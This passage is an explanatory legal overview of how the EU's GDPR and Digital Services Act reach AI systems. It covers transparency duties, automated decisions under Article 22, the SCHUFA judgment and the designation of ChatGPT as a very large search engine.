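# Using the GDPR and the Digital Services Act to Oversee AI Systems in the European Union

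## The two laws and the work of overseeing AI

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act (DSA) are two European Union laws that limit, among other things, what organisations may do with automated systems. The GDPR protects people when others use data about them, and it has applied since May 2018. The DSA places duties on online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. It began to apply to the largest of them in August 2023 and to the rest in February 2024. Both are EU regulations, so they bind organisations directly in every member state. They cover many AI systems, although neither is specifically about AI, because credit-scoring models use personal data, for example, and video feeds depend on ranking algorithms.

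The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to how risky their uses are. It also sets separate duties for the makers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Act's duties start in stages over several years. The GDPR and the DSA were in use before the Act and now operate alongside it.

Much of what the two older laws offer an overseer is algorithmic transparency, which means that an organisation tells the person affected, the public, researchers or a regulator how an automated system works or reached a result. *Algorithmic transparency and accountability of digital services* (Cole, Etteldorf and colleagues, 2023) describes transparency as a precondition for judging how algorithms affect people and society and for enforcing rules against the firms that use them.

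### The GDPR

Under Article 1, the GDPR aims to protect people when others process their personal data and to keep that data free to move within the EU (*CHAPTER I*, as published by the CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection authority). Personal data means information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as a name, or a location record or online identifier that someone could trace back to a person. Processing covers almost anything an organisation can do with the data, from collecting it to erasing it.

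The controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data, is chiefly responsible for all this. A bank that runs scoring software on its loan applicants is a controller, while a firm that only hosts the software on the bank's instructions is a processor, which has its own duties but a smaller role.

The GDPR applies to organisations of any size. It also covers companies with no office in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there, even free of charge, or monitor their behaviour there. The main exclusions are purely household uses of data and the work of police and prosecutors against crime.

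Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as creditworthiness, health or taste. A shop profiles its customers when it uses their past purchases to guess what they like. An automated decision, under Article 22 of the GDPR, is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If a lender's software evaluates an applicant and rejects the application with no human involved, the lender has both profiled the applicant and made an automated decision. Article 22, which is in Chapter III (*Rights of the data subject*), gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law.

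The right to information about automated processing is older than the GDPR. *The rights of data subjects* (Pfister, 2017), from a course taught by a lawyer at the Luxembourg authority a year before the GDPR began to apply, lists it among the rights people already had. Data portability and the right to be forgotten were among those due to begin on 25 May 2018.

Data protection authorities, the independent regulators that each member state must set up, enforce the GDPR. Where a company processes data across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment normally takes the lead and is the company's single point of contact. The CNPD's *CHAPTER VI* lists the authorities' powers. An authority can order a company to hand over any information it needs, audit the company, and enter its premises. It can then order changes, ban the processing, or impose a fine.

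### The DSA

The DSA's stated purpose is a safe, predictable and trusted online environment that protects fundamental rights (Article 1, in the adopted text reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, 2022). The act is dated 19 October 2022, and EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's official law database, lists it as in force.

The act covers intermediary services, which carry or store information that their users provide. Their duties depend on the type and size of the service, as the European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains in a 2026 report to the European Parliament and the Council. Every intermediary has some basic duties, hosting services have more, online platforms have still more, and the very large services have the most.

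A hosting service stores information at a user's request. *Who does the DSA apply to?*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, gives cloud providers, marketplaces, social media and app stores as examples. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads the information to the public at the user's request. Only part of WhatsApp meets this definition. In January 2026, Reuters reported that the Commission had designated WhatsApp as a very large platform because of its "channels" feature, which had 51.7 million monthly users in the EU. The designation did not affect its private messaging, since a message to a friend does not go to the public.

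A very large platform or search engine is one that has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and that the Commission has formally designated. The strictest duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company. The Commission made the first designations in April 2023. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU's Digital Services Act Just Became Applicable* counts 17 platforms and two search engines in that round, with duties from 25 August 2023. The DSA has applied to all other services since 17 February 2024, though micro and small enterprises are exempt from some of the duties. The Commission keeps adding services to the list, which has included ChatGPT as a search engine since 31 August 2026, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

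Two of the act's terms come up wherever it touches algorithms. A recommender system is an automated system that selects or ranks what a user sees, whether in a feed or in a list of search results. Systemic risk means a risk to society from the design, working or use of a very large service. Article 34 sets out four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and non-discrimination
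- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being.

The AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently from the Digital Services Act, to refer to the dangers of the most capable AI models.

National authorities and the Commission share supervision under the DSA. Each member state appoints a national authority called a Digital Services Coordinator, which supervises the companies that have their main establishment in that country. Only the Commission can enforce the special duties of the very large services, and it can also take over enforcement of the ordinary duties against those companies.

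A Commission case goes through several stages, which press coverage tends to blur. The European Commission's list of designated services, last updated on 6 November 2026, shows the early stages for the marketplace AliExpress. The Commission designated it in April 2023, requested information in November 2023 and January 2024, and opened formal proceedings in March 2024. None of these steps is a finding that the company broke the law.

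The Commission next issues preliminary findings, which set out its provisional view that the company has broken the DSA and the measures it is considering. The company has at least 14 days to reply and can see the Commission's file, except for confidential and internal papers. Only then can the Commission adopt a non-compliance decision, its final ruling that the company has broken the DSA. The decision orders the company to comply and may include a fine, and the company can challenge it in the EU courts. A case can also end without a non-compliance decision if the Commission finds no breach or accepts binding commitments from the company.

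### A person's data or a service's effects

The main difference between the two laws is that the GDPR is built around a person and that person's data, while the DSA is built around a service and its effects on society. This difference determines which kinds of harm each law can deal with.

When a bank uses software to refuse a loan, the GDPR applies because the software used the applicant's data to reach a result that matters a great deal to them. The DSA does not cover the refusal because the bank does not store and publish material for its customers.

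A video app's feed might steer teenagers towards extreme dieting clips. The GDPR still governs the viewing data behind the feed, but a single recommendation doesn't look much like a loan refusal, and its effect on any one viewer may be slight or impossible to prove. The harm shows up across millions of users. If the app is a very large platform, its owner must assess that risk under Article 34 of the DSA and act on it under Article 35, even if no victim has come forward.

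Pop and Debiasi make a similar point about explanations in *The Right to Information Evolved*. The GDPR requires an explanation of the logic behind an automated decision only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and content ranking, advertising and moderation often don't. The DSA requires platforms to disclose how their recommender systems work whether or not the systems meet that threshold.

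The division has exceptions. Users can complain to a Digital Services Coordinator about a breach of the DSA, and a data protection authority can open an investigation without a complaint. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, an online intermediary must comply with both laws whenever it decides why and how to process personal data, because that makes it a controller under the GDPR. The DSA leaves data protection law in place and draws on it. For instance, Article 38 requires very large services to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, as defined in the GDPR.

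### Three audiences for algorithmic transparency

The GDPR and the Digital Services Act provide for different disclosures to the person affected, to the public and researchers, and to the regulator. A disclosure that suits one of these audiences can be close to useless to another, so a company that discloses more is not necessarily more transparent to all of them.

When a bank's software refuses a woman's loan application, Article 15 of the GDPR lets her ask the bank for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 12 requires the bank to answer in plain language, normally free of charge and within a month. The regulation does not define "meaningful". Pop and Debiasi propose one test, which is whether the information lets the person do something, such as contest the decision. The model's source code would fail that test for nearly everyone, and so would a table of error rates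 for all applicants, because neither would show them what counted against them.

A researcher who suspects that employers are hiding job advertisements from older people needs the public archive that Article 39 of the DSA requires of very large services. The archive must be searchable and must record the groups an advertiser targeted or excluded. Article 26 also requires platforms to tell each user the main reasons why they saw a particular advertisement, but these notices are shown only to that user, so a researcher cannot study them for a pattern. The archive must not contain personal data about the people who saw the advertisements. This is right for a public record, but it means that individuals cannot use the archive to find out why a particular job never appeared on their own screens.

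A regulator needs still more information. Suppose the Commission wants to know whether a platform's feed pushes harmful videos at children. The platform's terms and conditions must describe the main parameters of its recommender system, and they might list viewing time and past likes. That may satisfy a curious user, but it does not reveal what the company's engineers found when they tested the feed on young accounts. Article 40 of the DSA therefore allows the Commission to demand an explanation of the design, logic, functioning and testing of a very large service's algorithms. Publishing all of that would expose trade secrets, a conflict that Cole and colleagues also raise, and would help people game the ranking. The Commission can receive it because its staff are under a duty of secrecy.

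Explanations also fail for different reasons depending on the audience. Pop and Debiasi describe three obstacles: companies that conceal things on purpose, people who lack the technical knowledge to follow, and mathematics that is hard to put into human terms. Plain language helps people who lack technical knowledge and, to some extent, makes the mathematics easier to explain. It does nothing about deliberate concealment, which can only be overcome by someone with the power to investigate beyond the company's answer.

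Söderlund (2025) makes a similar argument in *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, a doctoral thesis at Lund University on the GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act. Söderlund compares transparency for individuals with transparency for oversight bodies and concludes that the second is the crucial one for enforcement, because individual rights are not enough on their own. Söderlund treats the authorities' powers as only a first step. How much these powers achieve will depend on the authorities' resources, their will to use the powers, and their independence from political and industry pressure.

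### What an overseer must be able to do

Overseeing an AI system involves five tasks: identifying the system, learning how it works, checking the company's account of it, ordering a change where something is wrong, and punishing breaches. The table lists the main provisions for each task. The DSA column covers the rules for very large services, where that law is strongest.

| Task | GDPR | DSA |
|---|---|---|
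| Identify the system | Controllers must tell people about automated decisions (Articles 13 to 15); authorities can demand information (Article 58) | Platforms must describe their recommender systems (Article 27); the Commission can demand information (Article 67) |
| Learn how it works | People can ask for the logic involved (Article 15); authorities can obtain all the information they need (Article 58) | The regulator can require an explanation of the algorithms and their testing (Article 40) |
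| Test the company's account | Authorities can carry out audits and enter premises (Article 58) | Independent auditors check the company every year (Article 37); approved researchers can get data (Article 40); the Commission can inspect (Article 69) |
| Order a change | Authorities can order compliance, erasure of data or a ban on processing (Article 58) | The Commission can order interim measures (Article 70), compliance (Article 73) and an action plan (Article 75) |
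| Punish a breach | Fines (Articles 58 and 83) | Fines and daily penalty payments (Articles 74 and 76) |

The two laws differ most in the third row, on who checks a company's account. Under the GDPR, the authority mostly does this itself, whereas the DSA also brings in paid auditors and academic researchers, but only for very large services. For a smaller platform, the national coordinator can demand information, inspect premises and impose penalties, but the act does not provide for a yearly audit or special access for researchers.

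The order of the tasks also matters, because an authority cannot question a company about a system it has never heard of. Neither law requires companies to register their algorithms with a regulator before using them. An authority often learns of a system from a complaint, a press report or the company's own documents, and must then work out whether either law covers it.

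## Which AI systems the two laws reach

Whether the GDPR applies to an AI system depends on the data the system uses, and whether the DSA applies depends on the service it is part of. Neither law's reach depends on how capable or dangerous the system is, so a simple spreadsheet that scores tenants can fall under the GDPR while a far more powerful system falls under neither.

### Personal data and a controller

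The GDPR applies when someone processes personal data by automated means. With an AI system, it is enough that the developer trains it on text or records about people, that a user enters information about someone, or that the system produces a statement or a score about someone.

The GDPR covers personal data even if they are already public. A developer who copies millions of web pages to train a language model is processing the names, posts and photographs on them. False information can also be personal data. If a chatbot invents a criminal conviction for a real, named doctor, the invention is personal data about that doctor. The GDPR does not apply to a model that predicts turbine failures from turbine readings alone, but it would apply if the engineers' shift records were added to the data.

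The GDPR applies to each act of processing separately, so it may cover an AI system at some stages and not at others. If a company trains a diagnostic tool on scans that nobody can trace back to a patient, the GDPR does not apply to that training. It does apply as soon as a radiologist loads a named patient's scan. Lawyers also dispute whether a trained model contains personal data, which affects what an authority can order a developer to do with the model.

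The authority must then find the controller, who may differ from stage to stage. The developer is normally the controller for training, because it decides why and how to train the model. An employer who uses the finished model to sort job applications is the controller for the sorting, and a vendor who only runs the software for the employer is a processor. If the vendor also keeps the applications to train its next model, it becomes a controller for that training because it is using the data for its own purpose.

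OpenAI's European privacy policy names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the controller, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), so the Irish data protection authority takes the lead on ChatGPT. The GDPR's household exemption covers a person who asks ChatGPT how to word a letter to a difficult sister, but it does not cover OpenAI.

### Host, platform or search engine

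The DSA applies only to intermediary services offered to people in the EU. Article 3 divides these services into mere conduits (such as internet access), caching services (which briefly hold copies to speed up transmission), and hosting services. Only hosting comes close to describing an AI product.

A host stores information that its users provide, at their request, and an online platform also makes that information public. Under Recital 14 of the act, information is public when a potentially unlimited number of people can access it without further action by the user who supplied it.

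Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, apply these definitions to ChatGPT feature by feature. They argue that a user who enters a prompt implicitly asks OpenAI to store it, because the conversation history would not work otherwise. That would make ChatGPT a host, but not an online platform, since it does not make the prompts public. Users can also share a conversation through a link, but they think this does not make ChatGPT an online platform either, because no public directory lists the shared conversations.

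Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files and can publish in a searchable catalogue open to anyone with an account. On this analysis, they make one part of ChatGPT an online platform, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use them.

Under Article 3(j), an online search engine must let users search "in principle, all websites" on any subject. It may return the results "in any format", so they need not be a list of links. The words "in principle" allow exceptions for websites that block crawlers or charge for access. Lorente and Gardhouse note that even Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages.

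Article 3(j) defines a search engine as an intermediary service, but the list of intermediary services in Article 3(g) does not include search engines. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had wanted to list them and give them the liability protection of caching services, but the final text left this out. Lorente and Gardhouse infer that search engines are hosts because they store queries and build up search histories. Other scholars have not settled on an answer.

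The last criterion is size. Platforms and search engines must publish their average monthly users in the EU, calculated over six months. For a search engine, Article 3(q) counts people who submit a query and see indexed information in response. OpenAI counts only people who use ChatGPT for search, a spokesperson told Euractiv, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user, because the model determines when a search runs.

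ChatGPT passes the threshold whether the count includes all its users or only those who use search. For a smaller rival, the counting method could decide the outcome. A chatbot with 60 million users in the EU, 30 million of whom use its search function, would pass the 45 million threshold only if all its users counted. Below that threshold, a chatbot that searches the web has only the basic duties of an intermediary, such as providing a contact point for authorities and clear terms of service. The Commission can also remove a service from the strict tier, as it did with the video site Stripchat in May 2025. PPC Land reports that Stripchat's extra duties lapsed four months later.

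### The early dispute over chatbots

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models* that the DSA did not cover large generative AI models at all, which they called a "dangerous regulatory gap". They worried that anyone could now produce hate speech and fake news in bulk. They wanted lawmakers to extend parts of the act to these models, including its audits and procedures for reporting illegal content.

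Their legal argument depended on the definition of hosting, which covers content provided by a user. A user asks for a text, but the model writes it, so the user can hardly have provided it. They also relied on a Court of Justice judgment about the marketplace eBay, under which a company can lose its status as a host by leaving its neutral position, for example by promoting its users' offers. A company whose system writes the content is less neutral than one that promotes offers. Lorente and Gardhouse disagree with the conclusion but accept this point about the model's output. They base their own case on prompts and custom GPTs.

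Vermeulen and Lemoine, of the consultancy AWO, argued in 2023 that the Digital Services Act was more likely to cover chatbots as search engines than as platforms. They accepted that prompts, and perhaps even answers, might count as information that users provide, but most chatbots did not publish anything and so could not be very large platforms. A model that works from a fixed dataset arguably does not search all websites, and so may fall outside the definition of a search engine, but ChatGPT and Google's Bard had begun to draw on current web pages and could qualify.

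The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Hacker and colleagues were writing about a product that answered from its training, and Vermeulen and Lemoine about one that was acquiring web access. The text of the act stayed the same while the product moved into its scope. (The gap never extended to AI-written text that people post on social networks, since a network must deal with an illegal post whoever or whatever wrote it.)

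A more basic objection is that chatbots are not intermediaries. In Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), Bassini and Palumbo point out that the DSA assumes a service carries other people's content without editorial control, and protects it from liability for that reason. A chatbot, however, composes its own sentences. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, Joan Barata, a specialist in platform regulation, argued more narrowly for separating tools that help people search from tools that deliver elaborate answers, even where the answers start from a search.

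Supporters of the search-engine route replied that the Digital Services Act leaves the format of the results open. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), by Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, adds that the Commission had already put substance over form in December 2025, when it interpreted the word "provider" in its decision to fine X. Recital 119 of the AI Act also supports their position. Its example of AI providing an online search engine is a chatbot that searches the web and merges what it finds into a single answer.

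On the wording, the supporters have the stronger argument that chat with web search is a search engine. A recital in a later law shows that the legislators had this case in mind by 2024, although it cannot change the DSA. The neutrality objection seems to bear more on who is liable for a bad answer than on whether the service is a search engine. OpenAI could still raise it in court, because Article 3(j) covers only intermediary services and no EU court has yet ruled on how the article applies to generative AI.

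### The designation of ChatGPT

According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the Commission and OpenAI had in practice treated ChatGPT as a search engine with ordinary duties since 2024. But the number of users grew. Search Engine Land reported that ChatGPT search had 41.3 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the previous six months. By September 2025 it had 120.4 million.

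Even so, the Commission did not act at once. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that language models could fall under the DSA but that the Commission had to decide "case-by-case" (GDN Online). It was still assessing the matter in late April 2026, when OpenAI reported about 159 million users (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*).

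The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, based on a declared 159.1 million monthly search users. ChatGPT must meet the strictest duties by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, though some press reports give the end of November or December instead.

ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot in this tier (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The only other very large search engines were Google Search, with 364 million declared users, and Bing, with 119 million. The companies supply these figures, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing the method. OpenAI's user count has since risen to 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, according to its help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

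Under this label, the DSA's special duties for very large services apply to ChatGPT, but the duties reserved for online platforms, such as running an internal system for complaints about moderation (Article 20), do not.

Calling ChatGPT a platform would probably have given OpenAI less protection from liability than Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. Stan reasons that the law protects platforms from liability for what their users upload. But Article 6 of the DSA protects a host only for information that a user provided, so a court would still have to decide whether a chatbot's answer comes from the user or the company. Bassini and Palumbo would welcome some protection of this kind in exchange for making AI companies accept the DSA's duties on risk.

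OpenAI's help page also links to a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16, which requires hosting services to accept such reports. The company may offer the form out of caution or because of custom GPTs, so it is weak evidence that the chat itself is a hosting service.

### Chat without web search

In the single paragraph of reasoning it published, the Commission described ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web" (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). ChatGPT also writes poems, corrects code and talks with lonely people, often without searching the web. The Commission designated "ChatGPT" without saying whether the new duties cover all these uses.

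OpenAI's response was narrower than the designation. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* quotes its spokesperson as saying that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA". Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, gives an example of how the difference could matter. If a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, the DSA should apply. It may not apply if the user then discusses whom to vote for, although misinformation could come up just as easily in that discussion.

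The Commission has treated parts of a service separately before. It designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note, and it designated WhatsApp only because of its channels. Anyone can see the division on those services, because channels and private messages appear separately on the screen.

A single ChatGPT conversation can include some replies that use search and others that don't. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a figure of 46 percent for the share of queries that use search. Someone who asks about a child's fever might get an answer based on current web pages, then a reply about the dose of a medicine based only on the model's training. An assessment limited to search would skip the second reply, which could do more harm.

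One way to cover the whole service is to treat all of ChatGPT as a search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that training compresses much of the web into the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and that the model then retrieves facts from them roughly as a search engine retrieves pages from an index. People use both for the same purpose, so they think excluding one would be too formal. The legal wording does not support this argument, because a model that answers from its parameters is not searching websites. They rely on Recital 119, but the chatbot it describes does search websites.

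Under Article 34(1) of the Digital Services Act, a very large service must assess the risks from its design and operation and from "its related systems, including algorithmic systems". The act does not define a related system, but under Recital 84, companies should focus on the systems that may contribute to the risks, including all the algorithmic systems that may be relevant. Yaşar (2026), in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, interprets this broadly, so that it can cover a chatbot and the model behind it, although the drafters were thinking mainly of recommender and advertising systems.

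Vermeulen and Lemoine apply the argument to ChatGPT, but say only that "there is a case to be made" for it. The case is fairly good, because search and chat share an interface and a conversation history, and users may not notice when they move from one to the other. The Commission also said that the designation lets it investigate the functions behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system", but it has not said that chat is a related system.

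Even if the argument succeeds, its effect is limited. In their earlier work on Bing Chat, Vermeulen and Lemoine noted that a chatbot that is an integral part of a search engine comes under all of the search engine's duties, whereas a related system brings only the duties to assess and reduce risks. For a related system, the ad archive, for instance, might not extend to advertisements in chat.

The other limit concerns which risks a provider must assess. Suppose a teenager confides in ChatGPT about self-harm for months and the model never searches the web. On a broad reading of Article 34, OpenAI must assess the risk from such conversations because chat is a system related to its search service. On a narrower reading, OpenAI must consider chat only so far as it adds to the search service's risks, which this conversation does not.

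Even if the argument fails altogether, the Commission can still ask how the model works when it does search. Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that training data and the ranking of output affect the quality of the information people receive, so an assessment of search has to examine the model to some extent. Bassini's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, in Il Sole 24 Ore, treats the scope of the designation as an open question. OpenAI will have to take a position on it in its first risk assessment, due by January 2027.

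### Seven systems compared

The table shows how the tests apply to seven systems. The developer of an "open-weight" model publishes its trained parameters for anyone to download and run. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps, for instance by writing and running code.

| System | GDPR | DSA | Where neither law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Applies: the score is personal data about the applicant | Does not apply: scoring is not an intermediary service | Scores of limited companies |
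| Video feed on a social network | Applies: the feed uses each viewer's history | Applies: the network is an online platform, with the strictest duties once designated | A film service that shows everyone the same list of its own titles |
| ChatGPT with search | Applies: training text, prompts and answers can all contain personal data | Applies: very large search engine, strictest duties by January 2027 | No general gap |
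| ChatGPT without search | Applies, for the same reasons | Disputed: it may be a related system under Article 34(1) | Harms unconnected with personal data, if the related-system argument fails |
| Chatbot built into a social network | Applies: users' prompts and posts are personal data | Applies to the network; on a very large one the chatbot is probably a related system | The chatbot's separate app, for harms unconnected with personal data |
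| Open-weight model | Applies to training on personal data, and to organisations that use the model on such data | Does not apply to the model; may apply to a site that shares it or a service built on it | A private person who runs the model at home |
| Agent used only inside a laboratory | Applies only if the agent's training or work involves personal data | Does not apply: the laboratory offers no service to the public | An agent trained and used without personal data |

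A person's credit score is the simplest case because its purpose is to describe an identifiable person. The agency that calculates the score and the lender that uses it are normally both controllers, each for its own processing. The GDPR does not protect companies, so it does not apply when a bank scores a limited company, unless the score uses data about the owner.

Whether the DSA covers a video feed depends on where the videos come from. A social network shows what its users upload, which makes it an online platform under the DSA. A subscription service that ranks films it has licensed stores nothing at its users' request, so the DSA does not apply, even if the ranking software is identical and the service has 100 million subscribers. The GDPR still applies if the service ranks the films by what each subscriber has watched.

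Where a company puts a built-in chatbot affects whether the DSA's platform rules apply. Yaşar, writing about xAI's chatbot Grok, relies on the fact that users of X can open it in a tab and post its images directly to the network. Recital 118 of the AI Act similarly places models embedded in very large platforms under the DSA's rules on risk. Vermeulen and Lemoine were more doubtful about Snapchat's My AI, which users could reach only through private messaging. They thought placing a chatbot there was probably not enough to bring the messaging service under the platform rules.

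The same chatbot in its own app is a separate service, which counts as a platform or search engine only if it meets the tests on its own. Verfassungsblog calls this an asymmetry because the Commission can act against a platform that integrates a chatbot but not necessarily against the chatbot itself. A company could therefore face stricter duties for the version with fewer users.

The DSA regulates services, so it does not cover an open-weight model itself, which is a file. The site where people download the model may well be a service. If the site lets users upload models and offers them to the public, it is an online platform and must handle reports of illegal content. A company that adds web search to the model and opens it to the public may be running a search engine. But the developer provides no continuing service to people who download the file, so once a copy is on someone's own computer,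 the Commission has nobody to supervise under the DSA.

The GDPR reaches a little further than the DSA, because it covers some people who run their own copy of the model. A clinic that runs the model on patient records is a controller, and it cannot pass that responsibility back to the developer. A private person who runs it at home for household purposes is exempt. The exemption ends if that person puts the output on the open web, such as a faked photograph of a neighbour, but the GDPR then applies to that person's use of the model, and the developer may not be involved at all.

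The laboratory agent has the weakest coverage. The DSA covers services offered to people in the EU, so it does not cover an agent that only the company's researchers use, regardless of how many copies the laboratory runs or what they can do. Whether the AI Act covers such a system is a separate question.

The GDPR could apply if the developer trained the agent on text about people, or if the agent reads staff emails or customers' conversations. If the laboratory is in California and the company has an office in Dublin, the authority must also show that the processing is connected with the Dublin office's activities or with services the company offers to people in the EU. That may be easy when the agent works on the logs of a chatbot with European users, but hard when it works only on the company's own code.

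Even where the GDPR applies, it lets the authority examine only the handling of personal data. Inspectors could demand to know which emails the agent read, on what legal basis and who else could see them. The regulation would give them no ground to ask about the agent's ability to write malicious software if it had learned this from code that contained no personal data.

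## Challenging an automated decision

Article 22 is the GDPR's most direct limit on what an AI system may decide about people. It covers a narrow class of decisions, and most disputes are about whether a particular decision falls within that class.

### What counts as an automated decision

Each part of the definition has needed interpretation: "decision", "solely" automated, and "legal or similarly significant" effects.

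The GDPR does not define "decision", but recital 71 says it may include a "measure", and the Court of Justice interprets the word broadly. A score or ranking can count as a decision even if the company that produces it calls it something else.

A decision is not based "solely" on automated processing if a human is meaningfully involved, according to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in February 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and must consider all the relevant data. An employee who approves the software's output without reviewing it does not meet this standard.

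Many processes mix automated and human stages, so the authority has to look at each outcome separately. Suppose an employer receives 2,000 job applications and software passes 100 of them to a recruiter, who chooses five people to hire. The software alone rejected the other 1,900 applications, so Article 22 applies to those rejections.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal position, for example by ending a contract or denying a housing benefit. The meaning of "similarly significant" is less clear. Recital 71's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. Under the 2018 guidelines, most targeted advertising falls below the threshold, but some may meet it. For example, someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans may end up deeper in debt.

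### The exceptions and the safeguards

A controller may make automated decisions in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent.

The contract exception applies only if the automated decision is "necessary". Under the 2018 guidelines, automation can qualify when the number of cases makes routine human involvement impractical, but the controller must show that no less intrusive method would work. On a stricter reading, automating loan decisions would never be necessary, because a bank could always pay people to read the applications, even if that cost more.

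Consent is hard to rely on because it must be freely given. If a bank accepts applications only through its automated system, an applicant who ticks the consent box has little choice. The exception for decisions authorised by law suits public bodies, such as a tax office that uses software to detect fraud.

Even when the contract or consent exception applies, the controller must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, require safeguards and either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

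These rights let a person have an automated decision reviewed, but they do not guarantee a different result. For example, if software rejects a man's loan application, he can write to the bank, explain that the missed payments on his record belong to someone with the same name, and ask for a person to reconsider. If the reviewer also refuses the loan, he can complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

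### A ban or a right to invoke

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22 restricts automated decisions when nobody objects. The article gives people "the right not to be subject to" such decisions, and it appears among the rights that people exercise by making a request. If it also applies only on request, a company could automate decisions freely until someone complained.

The 2018 guidelines treated the article as a ban instead, and the article's structure supports that reading. The exceptions give people a right to human intervention when they ask for it. If the general rule also applied only when someone invoked it, a company would gain little from an exception, and it would be hard to see why the legislators had written any.

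The difference between a ban on automated decisions and a right that people must invoke matters most for those who do not know that software decided their case. If a lender automatically refuses 10,000 applicants and 30 of them object, the right protects only those 30, while under a ban the lender needs an exception for all 10,000.

In a December 2023 judgment about credit scores, the Court of Justice settled the main question about Article 22 of the GDPR. It described the article as a prohibition in principle, which people do not have to invoke individually.

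### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is Germany's largest credit agency. It calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the result to banks, shops and other businesses. In the case that led to the judgment (C-634/21), SCHUFA gave a lender a poor score for a person the court papers call OQ, and the lender then refused OQ a loan.

OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. The agency disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions because it only supplied information to its customers. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ challenged this in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether the score could itself be an automated decision.

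The Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a person's score and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could ask the bank for the logic involved, but the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would know but would have no duty to explain, because it had not made the decision. A company could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the scoring and the decision between two firms.

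This reasoning isn't specific to credit, so it matters to anyone who sells AI predictions as advice. For example, a firm might score prospective tenants from 0 to 100 and label each score "for guidance only". If landlords turn down nearly everyone who scores below 40, the firm is probably making automated decisions, despite the label. It then needs its own exception, and the contract exception fits badly because the firm's contract is with the landlord, not the tenant.

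The judgment is difficult to apply in practice because the Court did not say how much reliance is "strong", and the seller may not know how its customers use the score. One landlord may follow it blindly while another treats it as a minor factor, so the same score could be an automated decision only for the first. SCHUFA said after the judgment that its score was usually not the deciding factor for its customers. To test such a claim, an authority has to compare the scores with the customers' decisions.

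The ruling concerned an agency that calculated scores as a controller, so it does not make a vendor responsible for decisions when the vendor is only an employer's processor.

Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the judgment to a public employment service that had planned to use software to sort jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low chances of finding work. Counsellors would have had the final say, and a lower court had held that this kept the system outside Article 22. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling and sent the case back, because the calculation could itself be the decision if the counsellors drew strongly on it.

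The Court of Justice ruled again on automated credit checks in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract (C-203/22), but that judgment concerns what a company must explain.

### Drivers, couriers and credit cards

The ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola both have European businesses in the Netherlands, so drivers from other countries took them to court in Amsterdam. Some of the Uber drivers had lost access to the app after the company accused them of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the accusations, and in 2021 the district court accepted this.

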